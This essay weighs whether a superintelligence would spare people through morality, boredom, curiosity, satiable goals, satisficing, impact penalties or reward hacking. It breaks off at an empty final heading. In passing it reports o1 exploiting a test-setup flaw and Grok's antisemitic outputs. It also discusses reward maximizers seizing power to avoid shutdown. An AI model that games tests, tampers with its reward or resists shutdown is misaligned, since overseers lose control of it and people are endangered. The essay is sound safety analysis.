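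Müller and Cannon cite Immanuel Kant as holding that greater rationality brings stronger moral motivation, and Hume as denying it. They accept that an AI might have moral insight without moral motivation, but ask whether a system with no motivation at all would be dangerous. It probably wouldn't be, but a paperclip maximizer has a very strong motive that isn't moral.

Dung reports that in a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, about 65% of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism. About 41% favored internalism and 45% externalism. The argument for a moral superintelligence needs both realism and internalism. If the two views were unrelated, about 27% of these specialists would hold both. The true share is probably lower, since Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to be externalists. Also, many internalists claim only that moral judgments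 motivate people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and a superintelligence might be neither.

Dung's main objection applies even to the strongest internalism. Philosophers have long discussed amoralists, people who understand morality well, and may even teach it, but don't care about it. Internalists don't usually deny that there could be such people. They say that an amoralist who calls killing wrong isn't making a genuine moral judgment, because a genuine one would come with some motivation. Internalism likewise implies that a superintelligence that said "killing is wrong" and then turned everyone into paperclips didn't sincerely judge killing to be wrong, which Dung calls "not comforting".

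Even a genuine moral judgment might be outweighed by the overriding standing desire Bostrom describes. *The Orthogonality Thesis Is Not Obviously True* replies that developers train AI systems and can't simply write a desire into them, and that reflection can overcome strong desires anyway, as when people set aside instinctive disgust they no longer think justified. Neither reply seems decisive. Evolution didn't write our desires in directly either, but it still gave us some very strong ones. And although people overcome some of their instincts by thinking about them, many smokers keep smoking even though they know why they should quit. To show that a superintelligence would give up its goal, a realist needs to show that moral knowledge would give it a stronger motive than any it acquired in training.

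If moral knowledge did provide such a motive, people might still not like the result. Häggström cites Bostrom's discussion of what would follow if the right thing to do were to create as much pleasure as possible. A superintelligence acting on this would turn all the matter it could into whatever arrangement produces the most pleasure per kilogram. Human brains are far from the best arrangement, so it would rearrange the matter in them too. Bostrom suggests a compromise in which we keep the Milky Way and almost everything else is used to produce pleasure, but a machine that simply obeyed this morality would have no reason to agree to it.

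### Whether it would have to work out what its goal means

Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, offers realists an argument that doesn't require moral beliefs to motivate by themselves. It starts from the difficulty of defining a paperclip. Someone would have to decide whether staples count, and whether a paperclip still counts if it is 20 nanometers long, if it would snap as soon as anyone used it, or if nobody is left with paper to clip. Programmers couldn't answer every such question in advance, so the machine would have to work out part of its final goal for itself.

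Changing a final goal on reflection seems impossible at first because of what Petersen calls Hume's dilemma. If the machine has a reason for the change, the standard behind that reason looks like its real final goal. If it has no reason, the change is arbitrary and the machine hasn't learned anything. Petersen's answer is that the machine can seek coherence by adjusting its beliefs and vague goals until they fit together, without treating any of them as beyond question. He thinks people do this, as when Ebenezer Scrooge comes to value good cheer above money.

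Petersen admits that coherence doesn't guarantee ethics, since there could be a perfectly coherent Caligula who wanted as much suffering as possible. But he also argues that the machine's plans have to fit with those of its future selves. Because software can copy and rewrite itself, there is no sharp line between its future selves and its successors, or between its past selves and its designers. The machine would therefore treat its designers' intentions as part of what it was trying to work out, and would see that they wanted paperclips people could use. The designers' goals are connected to other people's in the same way, so the machine would end up trying to reconcile everyone's goals with one another. Petersen thinks that this plausibly just is ethical reasoning.

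The weakest step in the argument is from understanding the designers to deferring to them. A woman whose parents raised her to take over the family firm can know exactly what they intended and still decide to become a dentist. Petersen's reasoning best fits a machine built to be uncertain about its goal and to learn it from people, but such a machine would defer largely because its builders designed it to. He gives only about a 30% chance that superintelligences would automatically be highly ethical. He also makes an exception for goals simple enough to specify in full, such as making clips of an exact alloy, shape and size. The goal of computing digits of pi is even more precise, so his argument gives a pi calculator little reason to change its goal.

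Totschnig argues in *Fully autonomous AI* that an AI could change its final goal as it came to understand the world better, and that the usual view to the contrary relies on questionable assumptions about what goals are. Such changes seem likely in a machine that begins with a vague goal, but the claim that they would tend towards goals we would find worthwhile needs further argument.

Stuart Armstrong suggested to Häggström that we picture a superintelligence's changing goal as a path through the space of all possible goals and ask where such paths end. Under the orthogonality thesis, a path could end almost anywhere, while under the Moral Realism Tall Order, every path leads to the one true morality. There could also be a moderate number of endpoints, in which case a machine's final goal would depend on its initial one.

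### Whether it would stop if nothing mattered

A superintelligence might instead conclude that there are no moral truths and that nothing is worth doing. Even then, it might not shut itself down or lose interest in its work.

This conclusion, usually called nihilism, goes further than rejecting moral realism. *The Orthogonality Thesis Is Not Obviously True* conflates the two when it claims that if realism is false, nothing matters, and a commenter calls this a misunderstanding. Häggström is highly skeptical of realism, yet he argues about ethics almost every day. He quotes the philosopher Simon Blackburn, who isn't a realist but is as certain as the realists that stomping on babies is wrong.

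Even if the machine became a nihilist, that alone wouldn't give it a reason to abandon its goal or switch itself off, because if nothing is worth doing, stopping isn't either. To prefer stopping, it would need another goal, such as saving energy or avoiding pointless effort, and nihilism doesn't provide one. Hume's dilemma arises here too, because the machine would need a standard for choosing a new course, and it has just concluded that there is no objective one.

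Discovering that paperclips have no objective value would change very little for a paperclip maximizer, because its goal never depended on believing they had any. It could agree that paperclips don't matter and still compare its options by how many paperclips they produce. By that measure, switching itself off would usually be a poor option.

Nihilism would affect a machine more if its final goal was to do whatever is objectively valuable. If the machine became certain that nothing is objectively valuable, all its options would be tied, and what it did next would depend on how its builders had designed it to break ties. If it was less than certain, there might be no tie. Suppose it gives probability *p* to the view that some things matter, and that on this view curing malaria is better than doing nothing by *d*. On the nihilist view the difference is zero, so the expected difference is *p*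 × *d*, which is positive whenever *p* is above zero. A machine that goes by expected value will therefore choose curing malaria over doing nothing even if it is 99.9% sure that nothing matters.

Some people lose heart when they decide that life is meaningless, but the same belief leaves others quite cheerful, so the reaction is a matter of human psychology. A system trained on human writing might pick up either reaction. It might also imitate the fictional murderers who decide that if nothing matters, they can do as they like. Nihilism would remove any objective reason not to kill people, although it wouldn't give the system a reason to do so.

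## Whether it would be bored or curious

A person can think a job is worth doing and still get sick of it after a week. Some people think a superintelligence might likewise drop a dull task out of boredom, without deciding that its goal was mistaken. Others put their hope in its curiosity, and expect it to find people too interesting to kill. Both groups assume that any great intellect would share a familiar trait of human minds.

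"Boredom" can mean an unpleasant feeling or a signal to try something else. It can also mean the value people place on variety, which is why most would think poorly of a life spent repeating one pleasant afternoon. In people these usually occur together, but an artificial mind could have one without the others. A superintelligence would need something like the signal, because a system that never tried anything new would miss better ways of reaching its goal. It is much less clear that it would need the feeling or the value.

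### When trying something new pays

Suppose a system chooses repeatedly between two options. Option A always gives a reward of 0.6. Option B gives either 0.9 every time or 0.1 every time. The system assigns equal probability to these two cases, and trying B once will show which is true.

If the system has only one choice left, it should take A, because A pays 0.6 and B pays 0.5 on average. With 100 choices left, always taking A would earn 60. If the system tries B first, there is a 50% chance that B pays 0.9, in which case it stays with B and earns 90. Otherwise it gets 0.1 once, switches to A for the other 99 choices, and earns 59.5. The average is 74.75, so it should try B. Even with two choices left, trying B is slightly better, earning 1.25 on average instead of 1.2.

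The system tries something new here because the information is worth more than what it gives up to get it, not because it is bored. After that one try it has nothing left to learn, so it picks the same option 99 times in a row, and nothing in the calculation would make it tire of that option.

This is a tiny case of what decision theorists call the exploration-exploitation tradeoff. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give a much larger one in *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, on If Anyone Builds It, the online supplement to their book about the dangers of superintelligence. They imagine a superintelligence that wants to eat as much tasty cheesecake as possible and has a billion galaxies to work with. It might spend a million years and a whole galaxy trying every plausible recipe, never the same one twice. Once further improvements became negligible, it would turn the remaining galaxies into the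 best cheesecake it had found and eat that until the end of time. (They don't expect a real superintelligence to care only about cheesecake.)

The real world is more complicated than a choice between two options with fixed rewards. If conditions keep changing, or if there are always more possibilities to search, exploring remains useful, and a superintelligence might look curious for a very long time. Its goal would still determine what it explored. A paperclip maximizer would have reason to investigate new alloys, but not new kinds of music unless they helped it make paperclips.

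Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a calculation could replace curiosity, even though it is often impossible to say in advance what a piece of information is good for. Someone who pokes at an odd patch of soil for no particular reason may find buried treasure. They say a system could learn from past cases which kinds of oddity tend to be worth investigating, then routinely check the ones that take little effort. They add that human curiosity isn't especially well tuned. For a long time people were satisfied with the idea that Thor throws lightning bolts, while students today are often bored by the far more useful physics of lightning.

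This shows that a mind could explore well without enjoying it. But estimating the value of information takes computing power, and a mind with limited resources might use less of it if it had a built-in drive to explore.

### Curiosity as a reward for learning

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber has been designing curiosity drives since 1990. *Driven by Compression Progress* (Schmidhuber, 2008) describes an agent that stores everything it observes and keeps looking for shorter ways to describe it. Whenever it finds one, it gets a reward proportional to the number of bits saved. It learns to choose actions that it expects to bring more of this reward.

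For example, suppose the agent watches a lamp for 1,000 seconds and records one bit each second, for on or off. If it notices that the lamp alternates, it can replace the record with a rule that takes perhaps 30 bits, and it gets a reward of 970. After that it can earn almost nothing more from the lamp, because it already knows what the lamp will do. If a coin toss sets the lamp each second, the agent can't expect to find a rule, and it earns nothing however long it watches.

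Fully learned material and pure noise are therefore both boring. Schmidhuber's examples are an agent that sits in the dark and one that watches a screen of white noise. The agent is interested in whatever it is currently getting better at compressing. He thinks people choose music in the same way, avoiding both songs they have just heard ten times and songs so strange that they can't find any pattern in them. An agent with only this drive would lose interest in calculating pi once it had found a short program that generates all the digits.

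His first version, from 1990, rewarded the agent for making wrong predictions, on the assumption that it would learn from them. But no agent can learn to predict noise, so noise keeps producing errors, and the agent would tend to keep watching it. In 1991 he rewarded improvement in the predictions instead. Noise still caused large errors, but it had little lasting effect on the part of the system that made the predictions. Another part learned to expect this and stopped treating noise as promising.

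A superintelligence whose only final goal was compression progress would soon tire of most errands. Schmidhuber, however, presents curiosity mainly as an aid to solving external problems. He says an ideal learner would discover for itself when curiosity was useful, but that designers should build it in because real agents have limited computing power and may rarely receive any other reward. An agent that gets both kinds of reward will compare them. If another hour of sorting mail earns it 10 units of external reward and the most interesting alternative earns 4 units of curiosity reward, it will sort the mail.

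Even if developers add curiosity as an aid, a system could come to value it for its own sake. Yudkowsky and Soares allow for this, especially if early training rewarded the system for exploring at random. They suspect the system might later replace the drive with a more efficient calculation. That makes sense if it regards curiosity as a tool, but a system that values exploring for its own sake has the usual reason to preserve that goal and might remain curious indefinitely.

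### Boredom as one value among many

*In Praise of Boredom* (Yudkowsky, 2009) ranks boredom with sympathy and consciousness as one of the most important human qualities. It also points out how particular boredom is. People don't want to get bored with breathing, which repeats the same few motions for a lifetime, but they do get bored with replaying one level of *Super Mario Brothers*, even if the pixels change color each time.

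He suggests that people want "a steady trickle of mid-level novelty", in which they keep learning new things. Evolution presumably gave us this taste because exploring helped our ancestors, but we now want novelty for its own sake, just as people enjoy sex while using birth control. Aliens with different tastes might happily play the best level of the best video game for ever, or count a new shade of pixel as a new experience. They might also be so restless that they never played any game long enough to get good at it.

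One commenter asked whether this was the human idea of boredom or only Yudkowsky's, since plenty of people are content to succeed in the same way year after year, and may want a new car more for the status than for anything they would learn from it. Another mentioned people who enjoy playing *Mario Kart* thousands of times. These are fair corrections to his account of people, but they support his larger point. If people differ this much in what bores them, it would be surprising if every possible intelligent mind shared one standard.

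Because of goal preservation, a mind that started without a taste for novelty would have little reason to give itself one. Yudkowsky and Soares compare such a mind to a person who opens car doors only to get in and out of cars, and who is offered a pill that would make opening them delightful.

An AI trained on human writing is more likely than most imaginable minds to have something like our boredom. But this would be a weak defense against destructive behavior. Boredom makes people want something different, which isn't always better, and bored teenagers sometimes start fires.

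### The Makropulos case

The philosopher Bernard Williams thought that anyone who lived long enough would become unbearably bored. His 1973 essay *The Makropulos Case* takes its name from a Janáček opera about a singer who drinks an elixir that lets her live for 300 years. By the end she has lost all interest in life and refuses a second dose. If every mind would eventually become bored, a superintelligence might too, perhaps sooner than we would, because it could get through its interests much faster.

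Gorman (2016), in *Williams and the Desirability of Body-Bound Immortality Revisited*, reconstructs Williams's argument, which relies on what he called categorical desires, the desires that give a person a reason to stay alive. Wanting to raise a child is a categorical desire, but wanting to eat whenever one is hungry isn't, because it matters only if one is going to be alive anyway. If any categorical desire would be exhausted in a finite time, and each person can have only a finite number of them, then someone who lived for ever would run out, become permanently bored, and have no reason to go on.

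Two philosophers object that Williams asks too much of an immortal life. Aaron Smuts points out that people acquire new desires as they tire of old ones. John Martin Fischer asks why boredom should ruin an endless life when ordinary lives contain plenty of it and are still worth living. Gorman thinks Williams can answer both. There may be infinitely many hobbies, but a person's character and history limit which ones she can really care about, and she can't come to love oil painting just because she needs something to do. Williams is also worried about a person who rightly feels that nothing left could hold her interest, rather than the ordinary boredom that passes.

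Gorman replies that some categorical desires may be inexhaustible. If so, whether an immortal person ends up bored depends on her psychology. Some people might enjoy living for ever, although Gorman doesn't think anyone has good reason to bet on being one of them. Jeremy Wisnewski imagines someone who wants to master every musical instrument and is saved from boredom each time somebody invents a new one. Gorman objects that a new instrument, like any new activity, helps only if she can still find something in it to care about.

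This reply is even stronger for artificial minds. Williams drew his conclusion from facts about human desire and happiness, and said that the singer's having a human character was almost enough to support it. A paperclip maximizer doesn't have a human character. It would always have a reason to make another paperclip, and its desire to do so doesn't depend on finding anything new in the process.

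Williams's argument applies best to a superintelligence with interests like ours, which it could use up. But the argument doesn't address how soon that would happen (the singer had 300 years) or what the system would do in the meantime.

### Whether curiosity would protect people

In 2023 Elon Musk, who had just founded the AI company xAI, proposed making AI safe by making it curious. Comparing Earth with Mars, he said that a "maximally curious" AI trying to understand the universe would favor humanity because humanity is much more interesting than its absence. He thought this was better than programming morality into an AI, since someone would have to decide whose morality to use.

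The blogger Scott Alexander sympathized with Musk's reasons but attacked the plan in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023), on Astral Codex Ten. He mainly objects that being interested in something is different from caring what happens to it. Many scientists are curious about fruit flies, but the flies they study usually come to harm. A curious AI might find human suffering as interesting as human happiness, and make half of us suffer as a control group. Scientists have sometimes built colonies of very contented rats to see what would happen, but they returned to less pleasant experiments once they had found out.

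According to Schmidhuber's theory, an agent loses interest in a subject when it has finished learning about it, or when progress there takes more resources than progress elsewhere. So even if people never became fully predictable, being interesting would protect them only if the AI could learn more from them than from any other use of the resources they consume. *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, also on If Anyone Builds It, argues that people would almost certainly not meet this condition, because a superintelligence could build minds that were more fascinating to study.

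Musk's side can reasonably reply that biologists who study wild gorillas want them left in their forest, partly because captive animals behave differently. People are also the only technological civilization we know of, and so a rare clue to what others might be like. A curious AI should hesitate to destroy evidence it can't replace. That gives it a reason to preserve something, but a few thousand people might be a large enough sample, or detailed records might do instead. Alexander expects that a curious superintelligence would scan everybody, dispose of the originals, and run simulations that use few resources. He may be too confident, since we don't know how much such simulations would miss, but curiosity itself doesn't rule out his scenario.

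Developers would also have to make the AI curious in the way they meant, but many different goals can lead to the same behavior during training. Alexander imagines an AI that passes every test by uncovering Mayan cities in Guatemala and sending probes to the moons of Neptune. Its real goal might be to know the position of every atom in the solar system, and the easiest way to be sure of that is to empty the solar system. Another AI might measure interest by complexity and prefer random noise to people. The flaw in Schmidhuber's 1990 design was of this kind. He found and corrected it, but a small experimental program is much easier to correct than a superintelligence that doesn't want to change.

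*More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, on If Anyone Builds It, argues that events have already confirmed this worry. After xAI told its chatbot, Grok, not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated, Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic accusations. The episode shows that a developer can badly misjudge the effect of an instruction. It is weaker evidence about whether anyone could train an AI to be curious, because training an AI differs from writing instructions for a finished chatbot.

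Alexander thinks understanding the universe would be an admirable goal for an AI, as long as people's safety didn't depend on it alone. Human scientists can be intensely curious without harming people for their research because they also care about people, or at least fear punishment.

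## Whether it would stop once it had enough

A paperclip maximizer can never have enough paperclips, which is much of why people worry about it. But many goals can be completed. Someone who wants a cup of tea makes one and then stops. If a superintelligence's goal were like that, its best option might be to do very little, and people wouldn't have to rely on its morals or boredom to protect them.

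### Goals that run out

A satiable goal is one that a limited amount of resources can satisfy fully or almost fully. Whether a goal is satiable depends on how much value each extra unit of resources adds for the system. Suppose we measure resources in planets. If value is linear in resources, the billionth planet adds as much as the first. If it is logarithmic, each doubling adds the same amount, so going from one planet to two is as good as going from a billion to two billion. If value is capped at one planet, a second planet adds nothing.

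This matters most when getting more is risky. Imagine a system that has one planet and could try to seize a billion, but would keep only a thousandth of its planet if it failed. With a linear goal, it should try if its chance of success is better than about one in a billion. With a logarithmic goal, it would gain nine powers of ten if it succeeded and lose three if it failed, so it should try only if its chance is above 25%. With the capped goal, it shouldn't try at any odds, because it already has everything it can use.

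The logarithmic system is more cautious, but it would still take the billion planets if it could do so safely. Only the cap gives a system a reason to stop, and even a cap may not be enough.

### A million paperclips

Suppose a machine scores 1 if at least a million paperclips exist and 0 otherwise. It has made a million, counted them, and is 99.9% sure that it has succeeded. More paperclips can't raise its score above 1, but its expected score is only 0.999, because a faulty camera or a corrupted memory could have spoiled the count. Counting again and replacing any missing paperclips might raise its expected score to 0.9999, so it counts again. *Superintelligence 12* summarizes Bostrom's version, in which a machine that wants only ten paperclips always does better by making more sure that it has them than by stopping.

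A deadline limits how long an AI works but not how hard, so a superintelligence could still do a great deal of damage before the deadline passes. Arbital's *Task (AI goal)* discusses Disney's version of the sorcerer's apprentice, in which Mickey Mouse orders an enchanted broomstick to fill a cauldron. Suppose the broomstick scores 1 if the cauldron is at least 90% full by 1 p.m. The cauldron soon looks full, but the broomstick can't be completely certain, so it keeps adding water and floods the workshop.

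People don't behave like this, partly because they have other things to do. A woman who has locked her front door might go back once to check it, but she won't spend all night checking, because she would have to give up sleep. A machine with a single capped goal has no other goal to give up by checking again, so it keeps checking.

It's less clear how far the checking would go. Arbital's *Mild optimization* points out that if every plan has a slightly better alternative that takes a little more energy, the machine will want all the energy in the universe. But even if a probability never reaches 1, more resources may not always raise it. After a thousand recounts, the machine's remaining doubt might be that its whole picture of the world is wrong, and covering a continent with counting equipment might not reduce that doubt.

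Seizing the continent could also backfire. If the chance of a miscount is down to one in a million, and the chance that people would fight back and destroy the paperclips is one in a thousand, the machine would do better to leave people alone. But this protects people only while they can fight back, and the machine might calculate that they endanger its paperclips even if it does nothing. A cap therefore makes a catastrophe less likely but doesn't rule one out.

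The machine would stop sooner if effort lowered its score. Suppose each recount takes 0.0001 off its score. The recount that raises its chance from 99.9% to 99.99% adds 0.0009, so it's worth doing. The next one raises the chance to 99.999% and adds only 0.00009, which is less than the 0.0001 it takes off, so the machine stops.

### Settling for good enough

Another approach is to build a satisficer, an agent that accepts any plan above some threshold. The word comes from the economist Herbert Simon, and *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) stresses that satisficing, as he meant it, is more than a shortcut for approximating the best result.

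In *How to think about satisficing*, Tucker (2016) separates two reasons for choosing less than the best. A woman might accept $500,000 for her house although she could probably get $520,000 by waiting. She may want the extra money but find the viewings exhausting, or she may only want to pay off her mortgage, which $500,000 will do. Tucker counts only the second as satisficing. The machine that stops because recounts use too many resources resembles the exhausted seller. Unlike a true satisficer, it would start again if recounts used none.

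Arbital's broomstick becomes a satisficer if it accepts any plan that gives at least a 95% chance of a full cauldron. It can then fill the cauldron and stop. But the threshold has to be achievable. In the simple learning model in *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting*, an agent whose threshold is too high keeps exploring and never settles on an option.

A satisficer's weakness is that it accepts *any* plan that meets its threshold, including one that floods the workshop. If the threshold applies to the expected number of paperclips, it might also accept an absurd gamble. A reader of *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, a 2011 forum post by Armstrong, observed that a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of 10¹⁰¹ paperclips has an expected value of ten, which is enough for an agent whose threshold is nine.

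Yudkowsky objects that building a maximizer would also meet a satisficer's standard of good enough. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, he compares a satisficer to a very lazy person who could make hard-working genies, and who might find that making them takes the least effort. Arbital describes a satisficer as consistent but unstable. It approves of the way it makes decisions now, but it would also approve of other ways, including ones that never settle for good enough.

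Armstrong makes the stronger claim that a satisficer may have a positive reason to become a maximizer. In another reader's example, Sally, who will accept any plan with an expected value of at least nine paperclips, goes on a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets eight paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her nine, and if she turns those down she gets ten. Sally knows that as a satisficer she would take the nine, so her expected value is 8.5, which is below her threshold. A maximizer would turn down the nine to get ten, which raises the expected value to nine. Sally can therefore meet her threshold by turning herself into a maximizer before the toss.

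Readers replied that Sally could get the same result without rewriting herself, by choosing a strategy for the whole game in advance. They also said that the problem disappears if she counts anything above nine paperclips as no better than nine. Armstrong answered that such an agent is already a maximizer with a capped goal. It may have the same reason to keep rechecking as the million-paperclip machine.

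A satisficer that already has an acceptable plan has no reason to prefer becoming a maximizer, so the title of Armstrong's post is a little too strong. The satisficer's choice depends on how it breaks ties. If it picks whichever acceptable plan takes the least work and its job is to make ten paperclips, it will make them itself, since that is much easier than building a superintelligent maximizer. But if the job is to cure cancer, building the maximizer might be less work than finding the cure itself. Satisficing therefore looks safest for jobs that don't need a superintelligence.

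### Penalties for effort and side effects

If building a maximizer takes less effort than doing the work itself, a penalty on the machine's own effort may encourage it to build one. Arbital suggests also counting the effort of anything the machine builds. But it is hard to say what should count, because even a thermostat keeps acting on the world after its maker has left, and a rule strict enough to forbid building thermostats would rule out a lot of useful work.

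Another option is to penalize side effects. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) warns that an agent told only to move a box might cause major disruption if that made it even slightly better at moving the box. It suggests giving agents a limited "budget" of impact. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, write the idea as

U = u − μR

where *u* scores the task, *R* measures the machine's impact on the world, and μ sets how much impact matters. They cap *u* but not *R*, so that success can never make up for an enormous impact. For example, suppose *u* can't exceed 1 and μ is 1. Using an existing factory might give a task score of 0.99 and an impact of 0.01, for a total of 0.98. Seizing all the world's steel might raise the task score to 1 but have an impact of 50, for a total of −49.

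Measuring impact is the hard part, because everything a machine does changes something. Armstrong and Levinstein compare the world where the machine is on with one where nobody managed to switch it on. They suggest tracking millions or billions of unrelated facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and closing prices on the Shanghai stock exchange, and checking whether switching the machine on changes their probabilities. They don't want to penalize accidents that nobody could predict. A machine that serves a voter apricots instead of biscuits should still count as having low impact, even if this somehow swings a very close election.

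They admit that a powerful enough machine could take control of the world and set all these facts to whatever values it liked, so the penalty has to deter it before it gets that far. According to Arbital, a machine might also try too hard to have no impact. If it cured a patient, for example, it might look for ways to stop the cure from making any difference to anyone.

*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), the thesis of the AI researcher Alex Turner, measures an agent's impact by how much its actions change its ability to do a range of other tasks, and penalizes that change. An agent that seized a power station could do many more things, so it would receive a large penalty even if its own task needed the electricity. Turner reports that the method works beyond gridworlds, the very simple test environments he started with, without making agents worse at their intended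 task. But these agents were far too weak to look for clever ways around the penalty.

Some designs limit how hard the machine searches for a good plan. A quantilizer, which the researcher Jessica Taylor proposed, starts with the plans an ordinary process would produce, such as those a human worker would propose, and picks at random from the best 1% of them. This makes any particular plan at most 100 times as likely as it was originally. If a human worker would propose building a maximizer one time in a million, the quantilizer will choose to build one at most one time in ten thousand. This improves on the satisficer, although the risk would add up over thousands of decisions.

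In *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024) give an agent a range of acceptable results instead of something to maximize, such as buying ten apples or oranges for no more than a euro each. At every step, the agent chooses an action and works out what the remaining steps must achieve for the expected total to stay within the range. Usually several actions would do, so designers can have it choose the most cautious. The method is guaranteed to work when the agent knows all the relevant probabilities and can never return to an earlier situation, conditions that rarely hold outside a model. The guarantee also covers only averages, so an agent aiming for ten paperclips could toss a coin between making none and making twenty.

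Nobody yet knows how to make a superintelligence follow any of these rules. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) expresses the hope that a better understanding of how AI generalizes from its training will let developers produce agents that make paperclips "and then *stop*". It also cautions that we could have a formula for the right motivation without knowing how to train it into a system. *Low impact agency* (2023), a review of this research, describes the approach as promising but identifies serious problems even in defining low impact.

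### Whether anyone would sell an easygoing machine

Yudkowsky also argues that developers wouldn't be content with an easygoing superintelligence even if they could build one. If an OpenAI system escaped to the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, he says, the company would call it a failure and build another. Companies want to sell systems that can cure diseases and do new engineering, and those jobs take persistence. Training a system on harder and harder problems rewards it for noticing its mistakes and trying again.

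His example is o1, a model OpenAI released in 2024. In a security test, o1 was supposed to break into a program that had failed to start. The model found another flaw in the test setup and used it to start the program and make it output the answer.

It's hard to dispute that companies prefer persistent systems, but a system can be persistent at a task without having a goal that never runs out. A plumber may work until midnight to stop a leak and then go home once it's fixed. Customers also pay for systems that stop when the job is done, since a coding assistant that kept checking one program forever would be expensive and annoying. Commercial pressure could therefore favor systems that work extremely hard on a limited job and then stop.

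Yudkowsky would answer that even if some systems would stop, it takes only one that doesn't. Some people retire after making a million dollars, but others, like Elon Musk, keep going. A single system might also have many goals, and if even one were open-ended, it could always use more energy, including the sunlight that reaches Earth, which is less than a billionth of the Sun's output. This seems right for a system that has a messy collection of goals and that nobody can stop, but it doesn't show that training is likely to produce one.

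Yudkowsky also warns against taking comfort from unambitious people, because they have never had the chance to control the universe. Cegłowski's roommate may have been happy playing *World of Warcraft*, but he couldn't have taken over the world even if he had wanted to. Yudkowsky accepts that some people would turn down the chance.

### Hacking its own reward

A superintelligence might have an even easier way to get what it wants. In 2018 the cognitive scientist Joscha Bach tweeted what he called the Lebowski theorem, after the idle hero of the film *The Big Lebowski*. It holds that no superintelligent AI will "bother with a task that is harder than hacking its reward function". *The Lebowski Theorem of Machine Superintelligence*, a blog post, calls the tweet tongue-in-cheek. It also quotes a 1971 novel by Lem in which smart machines do a task only if that is easier than getting out of it,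 and some play stupid so that people will leave them alone.

Reward tampering, or wireheading, means getting a reward signal directly instead of doing what the signal was meant to reward. *The Lebowski Theorem*, a forum essay sympathetic to the argument, suggests that an AI might bribe someone to change its code, or fire gamma rays at its own memory to max out its score. An AI capable of killing everyone to make paperclips could presumably do one of these first, and would then no longer need the paperclips.

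Bach's argument works only if the AI's goal is the reward itself. A paperclip maximizer's goal is to make paperclips, and it can predict that changing the number on its counter won't produce any. Tampering with the counter would help it no more than forging a bank statement would help someone who needs money for food.

Turner argued in 2022 that training AI systems with rewards, as developers often do, doesn't mean the systems will end up wanting rewards. In reinforcement learning, a reward strengthens whatever processes in the system led to it. Suppose a trainer presses a button whenever a robot puts trash in a bin. The reward comes while the robot is dealing with trash, so it strengthens the robot's tendency to notice trash and pick it up. If the robot later learns how the button works, goal preservation gives it a reason to leave the button alone, since pressing it would train the robot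 to press buttons instead of clearing up trash. De Font Reaulx similarly asks whether reward in people is a signal that updates what we do or the thing we are trying to get.

Turner's reply shows that a system needn't want its reward, but some systems might. He has since accepted that language models encounter text about rewards before this kind of training begins, so they may already have thoughts about reward that the training could strengthen. He now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, though he still doesn't expect ordinary training to produce it by accident.

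Even a system that wanted only its reward might not be harmless. A machine on Bach's imaginary beach would still need electricity, and people might switch it off. Suppose it gets the maximum reward every second it runs, and people have a 1% chance of shutting it down each year. It would run for about 100 years on average. If it could reduce the risk to 0.1% a year, the average would rise to about 1,000 years, with ten times the reward. *Asymptotically unambitious artificial general intelligence*, a 2020 paper, argues that a reward maximizer would therefore have reason to take over the world and neutralize anyone who might interfere.

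That reason depends on the system caring about future rewards. If it cared only about the number on its counter right now, it could set the number to the maximum and have no reason to guard it. The 2020 paper proposes a system in between, which works in a sealed room with a human operator and cares only about its reward for the current session. The session ends when the operator leaves, so power over the outside world would come too late to increase that reward.

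A system that quietly hacked its reward and then did nothing would be useless to its developers, like the one in the woods. They would replace it and keep the systems that didn't tamper with their reward, or that did but kept working well enough that nobody noticed.

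## Whether it would leave ordinary work to humans

A superintelligence that always had more to do toward its goal might still refuse small jobs, because it could be doing something more valuable. A surgeon might pay somebody to mow her lawn because her time is worth more in the operating room, even if she doesn't think mowing is beneath her. Her opportunity cost of mowing is the value of the best alternative she gives up, which here is the operation. If a superintelligence's opportunity costs were high enough, it might leave the mowing and the accounting to us, and perhaps even pay us well.

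### What an errand uses up

The surgeon can't operate and mow at the same time, but software can do both jobs at once because someone can run a second copy of it on other chips. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay quoted in *Counting AGIs*, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei estimates that the computers used to train a powerful model could run millions of copies of it, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed. A superintelligence therefore doesn't have to put its physics work aside to order someone's groceries, although the errand does use computing power and energy.

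Computing power is limited too. According to a report listed in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, the memory chips shipped through 2027 could run between 33 and 171 million agents at once, using the best current models. If those agents did nothing but ten-minute errands, they could do roughly between four a week and three a day for every person alive. Even if agents are easy to copy, each errand takes up chip time, so it still matters what else the same chips could be doing.

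### Hotdogs and buns

People who expect AI to leave us some work often appeal to comparative advantage, the economist David Ricardo's idea that two parties can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at making everything. Yudkowsky illustrates this in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* with two imaginary countries that each want 30 hotdogs and 30 buns.

| | Freedonia | Sylvania |
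|---|---|---|
| Hours to make 10 hotdogs | 6 | 10 |
| Hours to make 15 buns | 4 | 10 |
| Buns given up for each hotdog | 2.25 | 1.5 |
| Total hours without trade | 26 | 50 |
| Total hours with trade | 25 | 45 |

Freedonia takes 0.6 hours to make a hotdog, and in that time it could have made 2.25 buns. Sylvania takes an hour, in which it could have made only 1.5 buns. So although Freedonia is faster at both jobs, it gives up more buns for each hotdog it makes. Both countries are better off if Sylvania trades hotdogs for Freedonia's buns at any rate between 1.5 and 2.25 buns per hotdog.

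In Yudkowsky's example, Freedonia and Sylvania trade at two buns per hotdog. Freedonia makes 60 buns and 15 hotdogs, which takes 25 hours, and swaps 30 of the buns for 15 hotdogs. Sylvania makes only hotdogs, and its 45 hotdogs take 45 hours. Both end up with the food they wanted, and trading saves Freedonia one hour and Sylvania five.

If a superintelligence is like Freedonia and we are like Sylvania, then having better things to do gives it a reason to hire us.

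### Scarce computing power and human wages

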